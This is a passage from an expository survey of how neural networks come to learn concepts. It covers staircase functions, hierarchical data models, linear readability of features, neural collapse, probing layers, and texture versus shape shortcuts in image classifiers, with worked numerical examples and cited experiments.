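The parity problem is the simplest example of data without such a signal. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 if an even number of the three are −1. The network has to discover which three of the d numbers matter. Knowing x₁, or even both x₁ and x₂, does not help predict the label, because x₃ is as likely to reverse the sign of the product as to keep it.

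Now suppose the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. It depends on the same three numbers, but the first term provides a signal for x₁ alone, and each later term adds one more number. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) call such a sum a staircase. They compare it to how a network might learn to recognise doors and wheels before it recognises a car.

The difference shows up in the gradient. Take a hidden unit that applies a smooth function to u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ and so on. While its weights are small, each training step changes them roughly in proportion to these amounts, leaving out constants:

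| Weight | Staircase | Lone product |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | u₂u₃ |
| u₂ | u₁ | u₁u₃ |
| u₃ | u₁u₂ | u₁u₂ |

In the staircase, u₁ grows at once because the label contains x₁ by itself. Once the unit's response varies with x₁, the second term, x₁x₂, makes u₂ grow too, because x₁ times x₁ is always 1 and so multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁ leaves x₂. Then u₃ starts to grow. If all three weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, they become (0.1, 0, 0), then (0.2, 0.01, 0), then (0.3, 0.03, 0.0002). With the lone product, every entry in the table is zero at the start, so the weights never move.

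Real networks start with small random weights instead of zeros, commonly about 1/√d for d inputs, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. Under the lone product, each weight then changes by an amount proportional to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a hundred times less than u₁ changes at the start of the staircase.

Abbe and colleagues used 30 inputs and a staircase with ten terms, the last of which was the product of ten numbers. A five-layer residual network learned the whole staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms from shortest to longest. The same network, with the same settings, learned nothing when the label was only the product of ten numbers. It therefore learned that product only when the label also included the nine shorter terms. Abbe and colleagues also proved that networks can learn staircases efficiently, although the proof uses an unusual method that trains one unit at a time.

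*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) is a later paper on more standard training, in wide networks with one hidden layer. It proves that a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs, is enough to learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁x₂x₃ alone. Any method that only weights fixed features, as lazy training does, needs a number proportional to at least d³ for either label. With 100 inputs, d³ is a million, so the signal from the first steps of the staircase greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but only if the features can change.

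The condition they found is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new number. The label x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ fails it because the second term adds two. In the idealised version of training that they analysed, with very many inputs, the network learns x₁ and then stalls. The condition is necessary and almost sufficient for learning the whole label. The exceptions are a few symmetrical labels, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which meet the condition but which the network still fails to learn.

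When the number of inputs is limited, a missing step slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that a network with d inputs needs about d^(k−1) training steps to find k new numbers at once, or about d steps if k is 1. For 100 inputs, that means roughly 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the product of three, ignoring constants. They proved this for certain labels and a modified form of training. In an experiment with 100 inputs and a staircase with large gaps, the error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group of numbers. An experimenter who stopped training during one of these periods might wrongly conclude that the network could not learn the missing concept.

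The stop sign gives the network the easier kind of problem. Let x₁ be +1 for red signs and −1 for others, and let x₂ do the same for octagons. The rule "red and octagonal" is then

(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4,

which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. It includes x₁ and x₂ as separate terms, so it meets the staircase condition. Adding the word STOP as a third requirement produces a similar sum with a separate term for each concept. By contrast, a label for signs that are either red or octagonal but not both would depend only on x₁x₂. If the two concepts were independent and each appeared on half the signs, neither would help predict that label alone, and a network might take much longer to find them.

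### From strings to pictures

All these results depend on data that is much tidier than photographs. In the random hierarchy model, a group of symbols has only one meaning, whereas a dark circle in a photograph could be a wheel, a plate or a hole. The hierarchy also has the same shape for every string, and the labels contain no mistakes. Cagnetta and colleagues tried their formula on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which they found comparable with what modern networks need. But they had to guess the number of levels and synonyms, and the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for the formula.

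Theorists have since proved part of the account. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from roughly mᴸ examples, under mild conditions on the rules. Their network's design matches the hierarchy, and they train it one layer at a time. The claim that shallow networks need vastly more examples is still a conjecture.

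Their proof relies on a general principle with three conditions. The label must correlate with the lower-level parts, the early layers must not overfit to aspects of the label that later layers should handle, and the training signal must be enough to identify useful features of the parts. Ren and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and do not claim they are necessary.

They also point out that a network generally cannot recover the exact rules without labels for the hidden symbols, but each layer can learn a substitute from which later layers can compute what they need.

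*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives a similar proof for residual networks, whose design and training do not depend on knowing the hierarchy. Its example for images goes from "this pixel is red" to "curved line" to "leaf". Because the hierarchy consists of simple and complex labels, the result is less directly about concepts that nobody labelled.

Other recent work relaxes the assumptions about the data. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lets a symbol expand into either two or three others, so the hierarchy can vary in shape. The original model makes all valid strings equally likely, but *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) makes some rules more common than others, just as some kinds of eye or wheel are more common in photographs. It studies diffusion models, which learn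 to generate data instead of classifying it. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) asked how many examples diffusion models need to learn the rules of a hierarchy. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) uses tree-shaped models to approximate natural language. These extensions make the data more realistic, but it still consists of symbols, and none of them measures how an image classifier learns a concept such as the octagon.

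Even where the theory applies, the concepts a network finds may not be the ones a person would name. In the small example with A, B and C, the first half of the string is A in class 1 and either B or C in class 2. The label is the same whether that half is B or C, so the same counting that groups two versions of one symbol would group B with C. Similarly, a network trained only to tell speed limits from other traffic signs would not need to distinguish a 3 from a 5, just as it would not need to distinguish two ways of printing a 3. It would need to tell the digits apart only if 30 and 50 had separate labels.

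## Many labels over the same properties: why concepts become linearly readable

Separate labels also affect how a network arranges the concepts it learns. The counting argument for hierarchical data explains why training would find a hidden part, but not why a linear probe can read it. A second explanation concerns the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so if many classes share a few properties, the network can compute all the scores from a few directions in the layer.

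### Four signs and two directions

Take four signs: a red octagon, a blue octagon, a red disc and a blue disc. A last hidden layer could represent them in either of these ways:

| Sign | Shared directions | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue octagon | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red disc | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue disc | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

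In the shared arrangement, the first activation stands for shape and the second for colour. The score for "red octagon" can be a₁ + a₂, which is 2 for a red octagon, 0 for the two signs that share one property with it and −2 for the blue disc. The other three scores add the same two activations with one or both negated. The separate arrangement has one activation per class and classifies the signs just as well.

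A linear probe can detect octagons in both arrangements, using a₁ in the shared one and a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄ in the separate one. But the results differ if we train the probe on red signs only. In the shared arrangement, the red octagon and the red disc differ only in a₁, so the probe learns to use a₁ and also detects the blue octagon. In the separate arrangement, it learns a₁ − a₃, which is zero for both blue signs, so it can't distinguish the blue octagon from the blue disc.

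### Learning several tasks at once

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) used this kind of test to find out when networks learn the shared arrangement. Each input had five hidden variables, drawn independently from a bell curve. A separate network turned these into a tangled list of 500 activations, about 4 per cent of them active for any one input. The network under study received this list and answered several yes-or-no questions about the hidden variables. Each question was whether the input lay on a given side of a random flat boundary through the five-dimensional space of those variables.

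After training, Johnston and Fusi examined the 50 activations in the last hidden layer. They split the space of hidden variables in half at random and chose a new yes-or-no question whose boundary was perpendicular to the split. They trained a linear classifier to answer this question, using 1,000 inputs from one half, and tested it on 2,000 from the other. In a stricter test, they used a linear model to predict the values of all five hidden variables in the half it had not seen. Linear models applied directly to the tangled input did well in the half they were trained on but much worse in the other.

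With one task, the activations collapsed onto a single dimension, which gave the answer to that task and little else. A second task added a second dimension. As the number of tasks passed the number of hidden variables, both tests approached their best possible results. The table shows how many tasks the network needed for the classifier to exceed 90 per cent accuracy, and for the linear model to exceed an r² of 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

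| Kind of training | Classifier above 90% | r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every input comes with all the answers | 8 tasks | 9 tasks |
| "Yes" and "no" are not equally common | 9 tasks | 9 tasks |
| Each task covers only half of the space | 14 tasks | 14 tasks |
| Each input comes with one answer | 11 tasks | 14 tasks |

The r² result is surprising because the answers indicated only which side of a boundary an input was on, not how far it was from the boundary. A linear model could still estimate each variable's value from the network's activations.

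Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified network that has a linear output. For an input x, the loss is

½ Σ [sign(Aᵢ·x) − (W r(x))ᵢ]²

where the sum runs over the tasks, Aᵢ is the direction perpendicular to task i's boundary, r(x) is the list of activations and W holds the output weights. The loss is lowest when r(x) is a linear transformation of the correct answers, so training pushes it that way. The answers to different tasks are related because they depend on the same five variables. If two tasks have directions 60 degrees apart, for example, their answers agree on two thirds of inputs, which is a correlation of 1/3. For directions that are nearly perpendicular, as random ones tend to be in many dimensions, the correlation is roughly

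(2/π) · cos(angle between the directions).

Apart from the constant, these are the correlations the hidden variables themselves would give. The answers to ten tasks therefore vary mostly in five independent ways, and training strengthens a part of the representation with about five dimensions. This argument is approximate. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies the same problem using exact solutions for the course of training.

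The tasks have to depend on the variables in a fairly simple way. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid of chambers and randomly assigned each chamber "yes" or "no". The answers to such tasks are nearly unrelated, and networks trained on them did not develop the shared arrangement. But when networks were trained on 15 ordinary tasks alongside more than 45 grid tasks, the arrangement was only moderately degraded. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) finds a similar effect in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Each task keeps the representation from being reduced to only the information another task requires.

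Johnston and Fusi repeated the experiment with pictures of chairs and simple shapes, which they first passed through a network trained on ImageNet. That network's activations failed the generalisation tests for properties such as an object's position. After two further layers had learned several tasks about these properties, the classifier generalised well and the linear model moderately well. ImageNet's 1,000 labels had evidently not been enough to arrange these properties in the shared way, perhaps because an object's name depends little on its position.

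An ordinary sign classifier also differs from these networks because its labels exclude one another. Johnston and Fusi's tasks are like asking separately whether a sign is red and whether it is octagonal, while a classifier treats a red octagon and a blue octagon as two different answers. If the four signs are equally common, the correlation between any two of the labels is −1/3, whether or not the signs share a shape. The labels alone therefore give no reason to prefer the shared arrangement, so any such reason has to come from the pictures.

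### A theorem about ordinary classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification can be enough if the pictures arise in a particular way. They assume that each picture has d hidden factors, which form a list z of length 1, so z is a point on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its pictures cluster around that centre with density

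p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z).

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, and a larger κ makes the clusters tighter. A fixed function g turns the factors into a picture, x = g(z). It must be continuous and turn different lists of factors into different pictures. All classes are equally common.

The labels must also be diverse. Every direction in the d-dimensional space has to be a combination of differences between class centres, such as v₁ − v₂. This takes at least d + 1 classes, and they can't differ only in the same few respects.

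The network computes d activations f(x) and then class scores w_c·f(x). The theorem states that if the network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on such data, then

f(g(z)) = Bz

for some invertible matrix B. The activations are then a linear transformation of the hidden factors. For example, they might be z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Neither activation is z₁, but half their sum is, so a linear probe can read it.

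The proof rests on the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. For two classes a and b, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities must then be the same in the network as in the data:

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z.

The paper also has a scale factor on the left, which the weights can absorb. The left side is a weighted sum of activations, and the right side is a weighted sum of factors. Each pair of classes fixes one weighted sum of factors. If the differences between centres cover every direction, these sums determine all of z.

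Three of the signs are enough to show this. Let z₁ measure how octagonal a sign looks and z₂ how red, and let κ = √2. The centres are (1, 1)/√2 for the stop sign, (−1, 1)/√2 for no entry and (−1, −1)/√2 for a blue disc. The log-odds of the stop sign against no entry are then 2z₁, and those of no entry against the blue disc are 2z₂. For a picture with z = (0.8, 0.6), these are 1.6 and 1.2, so the stop sign is about 5 times as likely as no entry, and no entry about 3.3 times as likely as the blue disc. A network that gives exactly the right odds for every picture must have z₁ and z₂ linearly readable in its last hidden layer. This does not require any examples of blue octagons, which do not appear on roads.

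### How well the theorem's prediction holds

Reizinger and colleagues first generated data that fits their assumptions and trained small networks to name the class. They then measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear function of the activations could predict on new data:

| Data | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| The same with 10 classes | 97.5% |
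| The same with 20 factors | 82.1% |
| The same with tighter clusters, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| The same with normally distributed clusters | 99.6% |
| The same with Laplace-distributed clusters | 85.4% |

The data in the last two rows break the assumption about the shape of the clusters, so the result does not depend entirely on that assumption. Results are much worse in the rows for 20 factors and tighter clusters, even though the data there meet all the assumptions. The theorem describes a network at the lowest possible loss, and real training may stop well short of that.

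The researchers next trained networks to name only the object's category in image collections where factors such as size and position were known. In Shapes 3D, the correlation between the object's true size and a linear prediction of it was 0.21 from the pixels and 0.99 from a convolutional network. For vertical position in the real photographs of MPI 3D, the correlation was 0.44 from the pixels and 0.71 from the network.

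The theorem does not fully explain these results. In dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, every shape appears at every position and size. The category therefore gives no information about size, the class centres do not differ in that direction, and the labels are not diverse in the sense the theorem requires. Size was still readable from the convolutional network, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.62 from the pixels. The architecture may account for some of this, but the experiment did not compare the trained networks with untrained ones, so it cannot show how much.

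Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks in their test on ImageNet-X. In this dataset, people marked how ImageNet photographs differ from what is typical, for example by being darker. The researchers probed the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Most of the 17 factors, including texture and shape, were readable significantly above chance. Some, such as "darker" and "brighter", were also readable from untrained networks or from the pixels. The researchers say that these factors are probably not the true hidden factors of the photographs, so the test supports the theorem only indirectly.

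### Why "stop sign or not" guarantees less

Suppose a network has just two labels, "stop sign" and "not a stop sign". There is now only one difference between class centres. If the centres are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, −1)/√2, and κ is again √2, the lowest loss fixes

2z₁ + 2z₂

and nothing else. A picture with z = (0.8, 0.6) looks more octagonal than red, and one with z = (0.6, 0.8) looks more red than octagonal. Both give 2.8, so the network can assign them the same activations without any cost. A blue octagon and a red disc both give zero. If the last hidden layer keeps only this sum, no probe on it can tell the two signs apart.

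The difficulty remains even though real pictures without stop signs would not form one neat cluster. With two classes, the last hidden layer affects the loss only through a single number, the difference between the two scores. Training can discard other information, as it did in Johnston and Fusi's networks with one task, where the activations collapsed onto one dimension.

This matters for the claim by Dankworth and Schwalbe because their example was a network trained only to recognise stop signs, whereas the sign classifiers in which Dankworth and colleagues later found octagons and red had many labels. The example is therefore a less favourable case than the experiment, and the "may" in the original claim is appropriate. A network with a single label could still represent octagons and red in earlier layers, since each helps to predict the label.

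More labels don't always help, either. In the German benchmark, the octagon and the word STOP always appear together, so any two class centres differ in both properties or in neither. However many other signs we add, the labels can determine a combination of the two properties but not each one separately. To separate them, the theorem would need a class of octagons without STOP, or of other shapes with it.

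### Neural collapse

Training can also remove detail that had appeared in the last hidden layer. People often keep training a classifier after it classifies every training picture correctly, because the loss can still fall as the probabilities it gives the correct labels approach 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 convolutional networks of three kinds on seven collections of pictures, including ImageNet.

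They found that the activations for each class move towards their average, so that all training pictures of stop signs end up at almost the same point. The class averages also move apart until they are all the same distance from the overall average and every pair is the same distance apart. They call the whole process neural collapse.

To measure the shrinking, they compare the variation within classes, Σ_W, with the variation between class averages, Σ_B:

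trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where C is the number of classes and † denotes a generalised inverse. With a single activation, this is just one variance divided by the other and then by C. Suppose two stop signs produce activations of 1 and 3, and two other signs produce −3 and −1. The class averages are 2 and −2, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 4, so the measure is 1/4/2 = 0.125. If the activations shrink to 1.9 and 2.1, and to −2.1 and −1.9, it falls to 0.00125. In the experiments, it kept falling long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures.

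Collapse is consistent with the theorem that the last hidden layer keeps all the factors, because the theorem's clusters overlap. With overlapping clusters, the correct probabilities vary from one stop sign to the next, and a network needs the factors to compute them. If the network can separate its training classes completely, the best probability for every training picture of a stop sign is 1, and the differences between those pictures no longer help. The poor result for tight clusters in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment may be an early sign of the same effect.

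The equal spacing of the classes is just as important for probes. The cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches

−1/(C − 1).

For the four signs, this is −1/3, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The red octagon is then no closer to the blue octagon than to the blue disc. This is the separate arrangement again, so the layer no longer shows that two of the signs share a shape.

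A probe can still detect octagons when the signs lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, because a flat boundary can separate any two corners from the other two. For the same reason, a probe can detect the arbitrary pair "red octagon or blue disc" equally well. In the shared arrangement, these two signs lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Researchers can therefore check a probe for "octagonal" on the last hidden layer by also training probes for arbitrary groups of classes. If those probes work as well, the success of the "octagonal" probe shows only that the network separates the classes.

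Collapse is usually incomplete. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that activations in the deepest layer vary less within classes than those in intermediate layers, but do not collapse completely. A probe may also still be able to read the small differences that remain by using large weights. Papyan and colleagues measured the reduced variation within classes on training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a network whose activations do not collapse in the same way on new images.

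It is also unclear how much collapse is desirable. Papyan and colleagues found that the extra training raised accuracy on new pictures by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but lowered it by 2.7 points for one of the ImageNet networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training pictures went with worse results on new pictures or new tasks. We would expect worse results on a new task if it depends on details that weren't needed to predict the old labels.

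### Which layer to probe

The last hidden layer is a poor place to look for a concept that varies within a class, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a lamp in a bedroom, and moving back one layer may not be enough. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured collapse across the layers of three kinds of network, trained on five collections of small images, in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*. In most cases, the variation within classes fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off, so most of the reduction happened well before the last layer. The class averages kept moving apart through the later layers.

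The pattern depended on how hard the task was. For handwritten digits and house numbers, choosing the nearest class average in one of the earlier layers gave the same answers as the whole network. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the final layers, and training did not noticeably reduce the variation within classes. Parker and colleagues used only training pictures, and they trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy because it produces stronger collapse. Their curves may therefore exaggerate how early an ordinary classifier loses detail.

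No single layer is best for every concept, so it is safer to probe them all. Konz and colleagues' texture probe did best in the middle of its network, and researchers found a concept missing from the late layers of a network for motorway driving. An image's class determines whether it contains an octagon, so an octagon probe on the late layers may only be recognising stop signs. Its scores are better evidence of an octagon concept in layers where a probe cannot pick out arbitrary groups of classes equally well.

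## Shape, colour and texture: which concept is learned when several predict the label

The octagon and the word STOP always appear together on German stop signs, so we can't tell from photographs of them which of the two a classifier relies on. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this kind of question with artificial pictures, controlling how well colour, shape and texture predicted the label. They also probed their networks before training, a baseline that the traffic-sign experiments lack.

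### Before and after training

Each picture in the main dataset, Trifeature, shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The object is placed at random and rotated by up to 45 degrees. Each combination has 100 versions, making 100,000 pictures in all.

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights to name one of the three properties. Each network had seven possible answers and 3,430 training pictures, in which the three properties varied independently. The test pictures had values of the other two properties that were absent from training, so a network trained to name colours might be tested on triangles without having seen any. The researchers froze the trained networks and trained linear probes to read all three properties from the upper layers. Guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time.

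In the untrained networks, all three properties were readable well above chance, with colour the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly readable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. All three properties became harder to read in AlexNet's later layers, possibly because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed those layers to 29 units each. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, by contrast, random layers made the digits easier to read.

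Training a network to name one of the three properties (shape, colour or texture) made that property easier to read from the network, unless it could already be read perfectly. The other two generally became harder to read than before training, but accuracy stayed above chance.

The pattern was the same for a second collection, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. The large letter served as the shape and the small one as the texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for an untrained ResNet-50 was about 25 per cent.

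These baselines suggest that training contributes little to the near-perfect scores of the traffic-sign probes for red. The octagon is less clear, because probes could detect shape in untrained networks but did so more accurately after training on labels that required it. Untrained networks may do even better on traffic signs than on the Trifeature objects, because the signs fill most of the picture and are nearly upright.

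Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole layers between networks. For each network, they measured how much a layer's activations differed between every pair of pictures, then correlated these differences with those from another network. Networks trained on different properties resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks. Two networks trained to name shapes had a correlation of 0.624, about the same as two untrained networks (0.619), while two trained to name textures had a correlation of 0.408. Networks that have learned the same concept can therefore appear quite different by this measure.

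### Two properties that both predict the label

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired each shape with one colour, so a network could predict the label from either property. Every triangle might be red, for example, and every trapezoid orange. They trained the probes on pictures in which shape and colour varied independently.

Colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape was much less readable. In two of the three layers probed, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape was paired with texture instead, shape was the easier of the two to read, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, colour was also easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Untrained networks show the same order.

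A concept can predict the label perfectly and still become weaker in training, because it may be redundant once the network has an easier one. This limits the claim that networks learn task-related concepts.

Hermann and Lampinen next made one property predict the label perfectly and varied how often a second one matched it. Training generally left the second property as easy to read as before or made it harder to read, by about the same amount however often the two matched. The second property became slightly easier to read only when they matched 90 per cent of the time. Hermann and Lampinen had expected it to become more readable as the match improved.

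In their last experiment, the researchers used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures, and neither property predicted the label perfectly. A weighted sum of the first half of the list was enough to find the easy property. The hard one depended on whether exactly one of two numbers in the second half was 1. Neither number helps alone, just as knowing only a sign's colour doesn't reveal whether it is red or octagonal but not both. The hard property matched the label in 90 per cent of the lists, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

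When the easy property matched the label in 80 per cent of the lists, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. It lost some accuracy by using the property that was easier to learn. A probe could reliably decode the hard property from the last hidden layer only when the network used that property, and a more powerful probe with its own hidden layer did little better. But a probe could decode single numbers from the second half of the list with about 80 per cent accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard property without computing it.

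The result can also change during training. With the easy property at 65 per cent, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. A probe early in training would have overstated how much the finished network relied on the easy property.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied colours, textures and shapes again, using somewhat simpler pictures. It reported that a feature's complexity is only one of several properties that affect how networks represent it.

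These results suggest that a network may neglect the lettering on stop signs if it can use the octagon, since both carry the same information about the label. This would fit the lower probe scores for STOP, although those scores have other possible explanations.

### Why the easier property wins

The gradient explains part of this preference. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network's score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures colour and x₂ measures shape. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, a training step with cross-entropy changes each weight by

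η · (1 − p) · y · xₖ

where η is the step size. The factor 1 − p is the same for both weights. Once the network is confident of the right answer, neither weight changes much, even if only one of the properties is responsible for that confidence.

Suppose colour gives a strong signal, x₁ = 3y, and shape a weak one, x₂ = y. If both weights start at zero, the colour weight grows three times as fast. When the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, the score for a picture with y = 1 is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and p is 0.993. The factor 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the weights now grow 75 times more slowly. Training has almost stopped with the shape weight at 0.5, a tenth of what the network would have needed to reach the same p without colour.

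If we show the network an object with the shape of one class and the colour of the other, the score is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the network classifies it by colour.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a case in which a feature that is common within a class slows the learning of a rarer one, and calls this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to classify points on a plane. In one version of the data, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other training methods and changes to the network's design did not make it use both.

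Exceptions can help the network learn the neglected property. If a training picture combines the shape of its own class with the colour of the other, the network in the example gives the correct label a probability of only 0.018. The factor 1 − p is then 0.982, so this picture changes the shape weight about as much as 147 ordinary ones. A few such pictures could greatly change what the network learns.

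### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

They created data with two classes and two features. Each feature is a number that tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right class. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor and spread it over 100 inputs. One feature, the "core" feature, had a predictivity of 0.9. The other, the shortcut, was no more predictive but was amplified more. They could calculate the best possible classifier for this data, so they could measure how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier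 did.

Networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, if it was amplified enough. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and adding layers increased this bias.

Networks without a nonlinear step showed little bias, unlike the linear classifier in the colour and shape example, because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. Some errors always remain, and the loss of a linear classifier has one best solution, which doesn't depend on the scale of the features. In the colour and shape example, both properties fit every label, so many different weights can predict the labels, and training slows down near the first ones it reaches.

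With one very wide hidden layer that sets negative values to zero, the trade-off between the two features is simple. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 0.8 to μ = 0.84. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.5 times (1.28/0.84) the other's. The proof relies on several approximations, including lazy training, in which weights hardly move, so it is of little use for predicting which new concepts a network would form.

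Making a feature larger in a picture can make it more available. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. It still did so when the larger shape was less predictive but four times as available. This may explain why classifiers often rely on the background, which usually takes up more of the picture than the object.

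The two causes are harder to separate in data that wasn't designed for the purpose. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability that researchers can apply to a shortcut in photographs, but its values rose as the shortcut became more predictive. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one sooner.

### Texture in ImageNet classifiers

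Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that ImageNet classifiers tend to classify images by texture, while people use shape. They tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the share of these pictures that it classifies by shape. Hermann and colleagues point out that a network with a low shape bias might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

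Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces the original textures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared such networks with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with copies of it in which they retrained only the last layer:

| How the ResNet-50 was trained | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
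|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet, last layer retrained on Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet, last layer retrained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer raised the shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent without changing the earlier layers. The ordinary network must therefore have represented more about shape than it used. Hermann and Lampinen mention similar evidence from earlier work, in which shape was easier to read than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network. But 34.0 per cent is far below the 81.4 per cent of the network trained entirely on stylised pictures, so the weights of the last layer explain only part of the ordinary network's low shape bias.

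The preference for texture seems to contradict the Trifeature experiments, in which networks favoured shape, but differences between the pictures could explain this. A Trifeature shape is a clean outline that changes only in position and angle. In photographs, a dog's outline changes with its pose and the camera's viewpoint, while its fur looks much the same. Texture can also cover more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues describe a study by Tartaglini and others in which the conflicting texture filled the background as well as the object. As the researchers faded the background, networks classified more pictures by shape.

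A preference for texture is thus not a fixed property of image classifiers, and the figures in the table shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer also raised the shape bias of a vision transformer. But convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs still use texture-like shortcuts. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) filtered pictures to keep only certain spatial frequencies, and found that a ResNet-50 trained on ten ImageNet classes could still recognise some of them. The network relied strongly on these frequencies for airliners, Siamese cats, oxen, zebras and container ships. The experiment didn't measure shape bias, and it doesn't show whether much larger, newer models would favour shape or texture.

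### Watermarks on cartons

Text on a stop sign is part of what makes it a stop sign, but some text in ImageNet predicts a label only because of where the photographs came from. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used VGG-16 that relies on these characters to recognise cartons.

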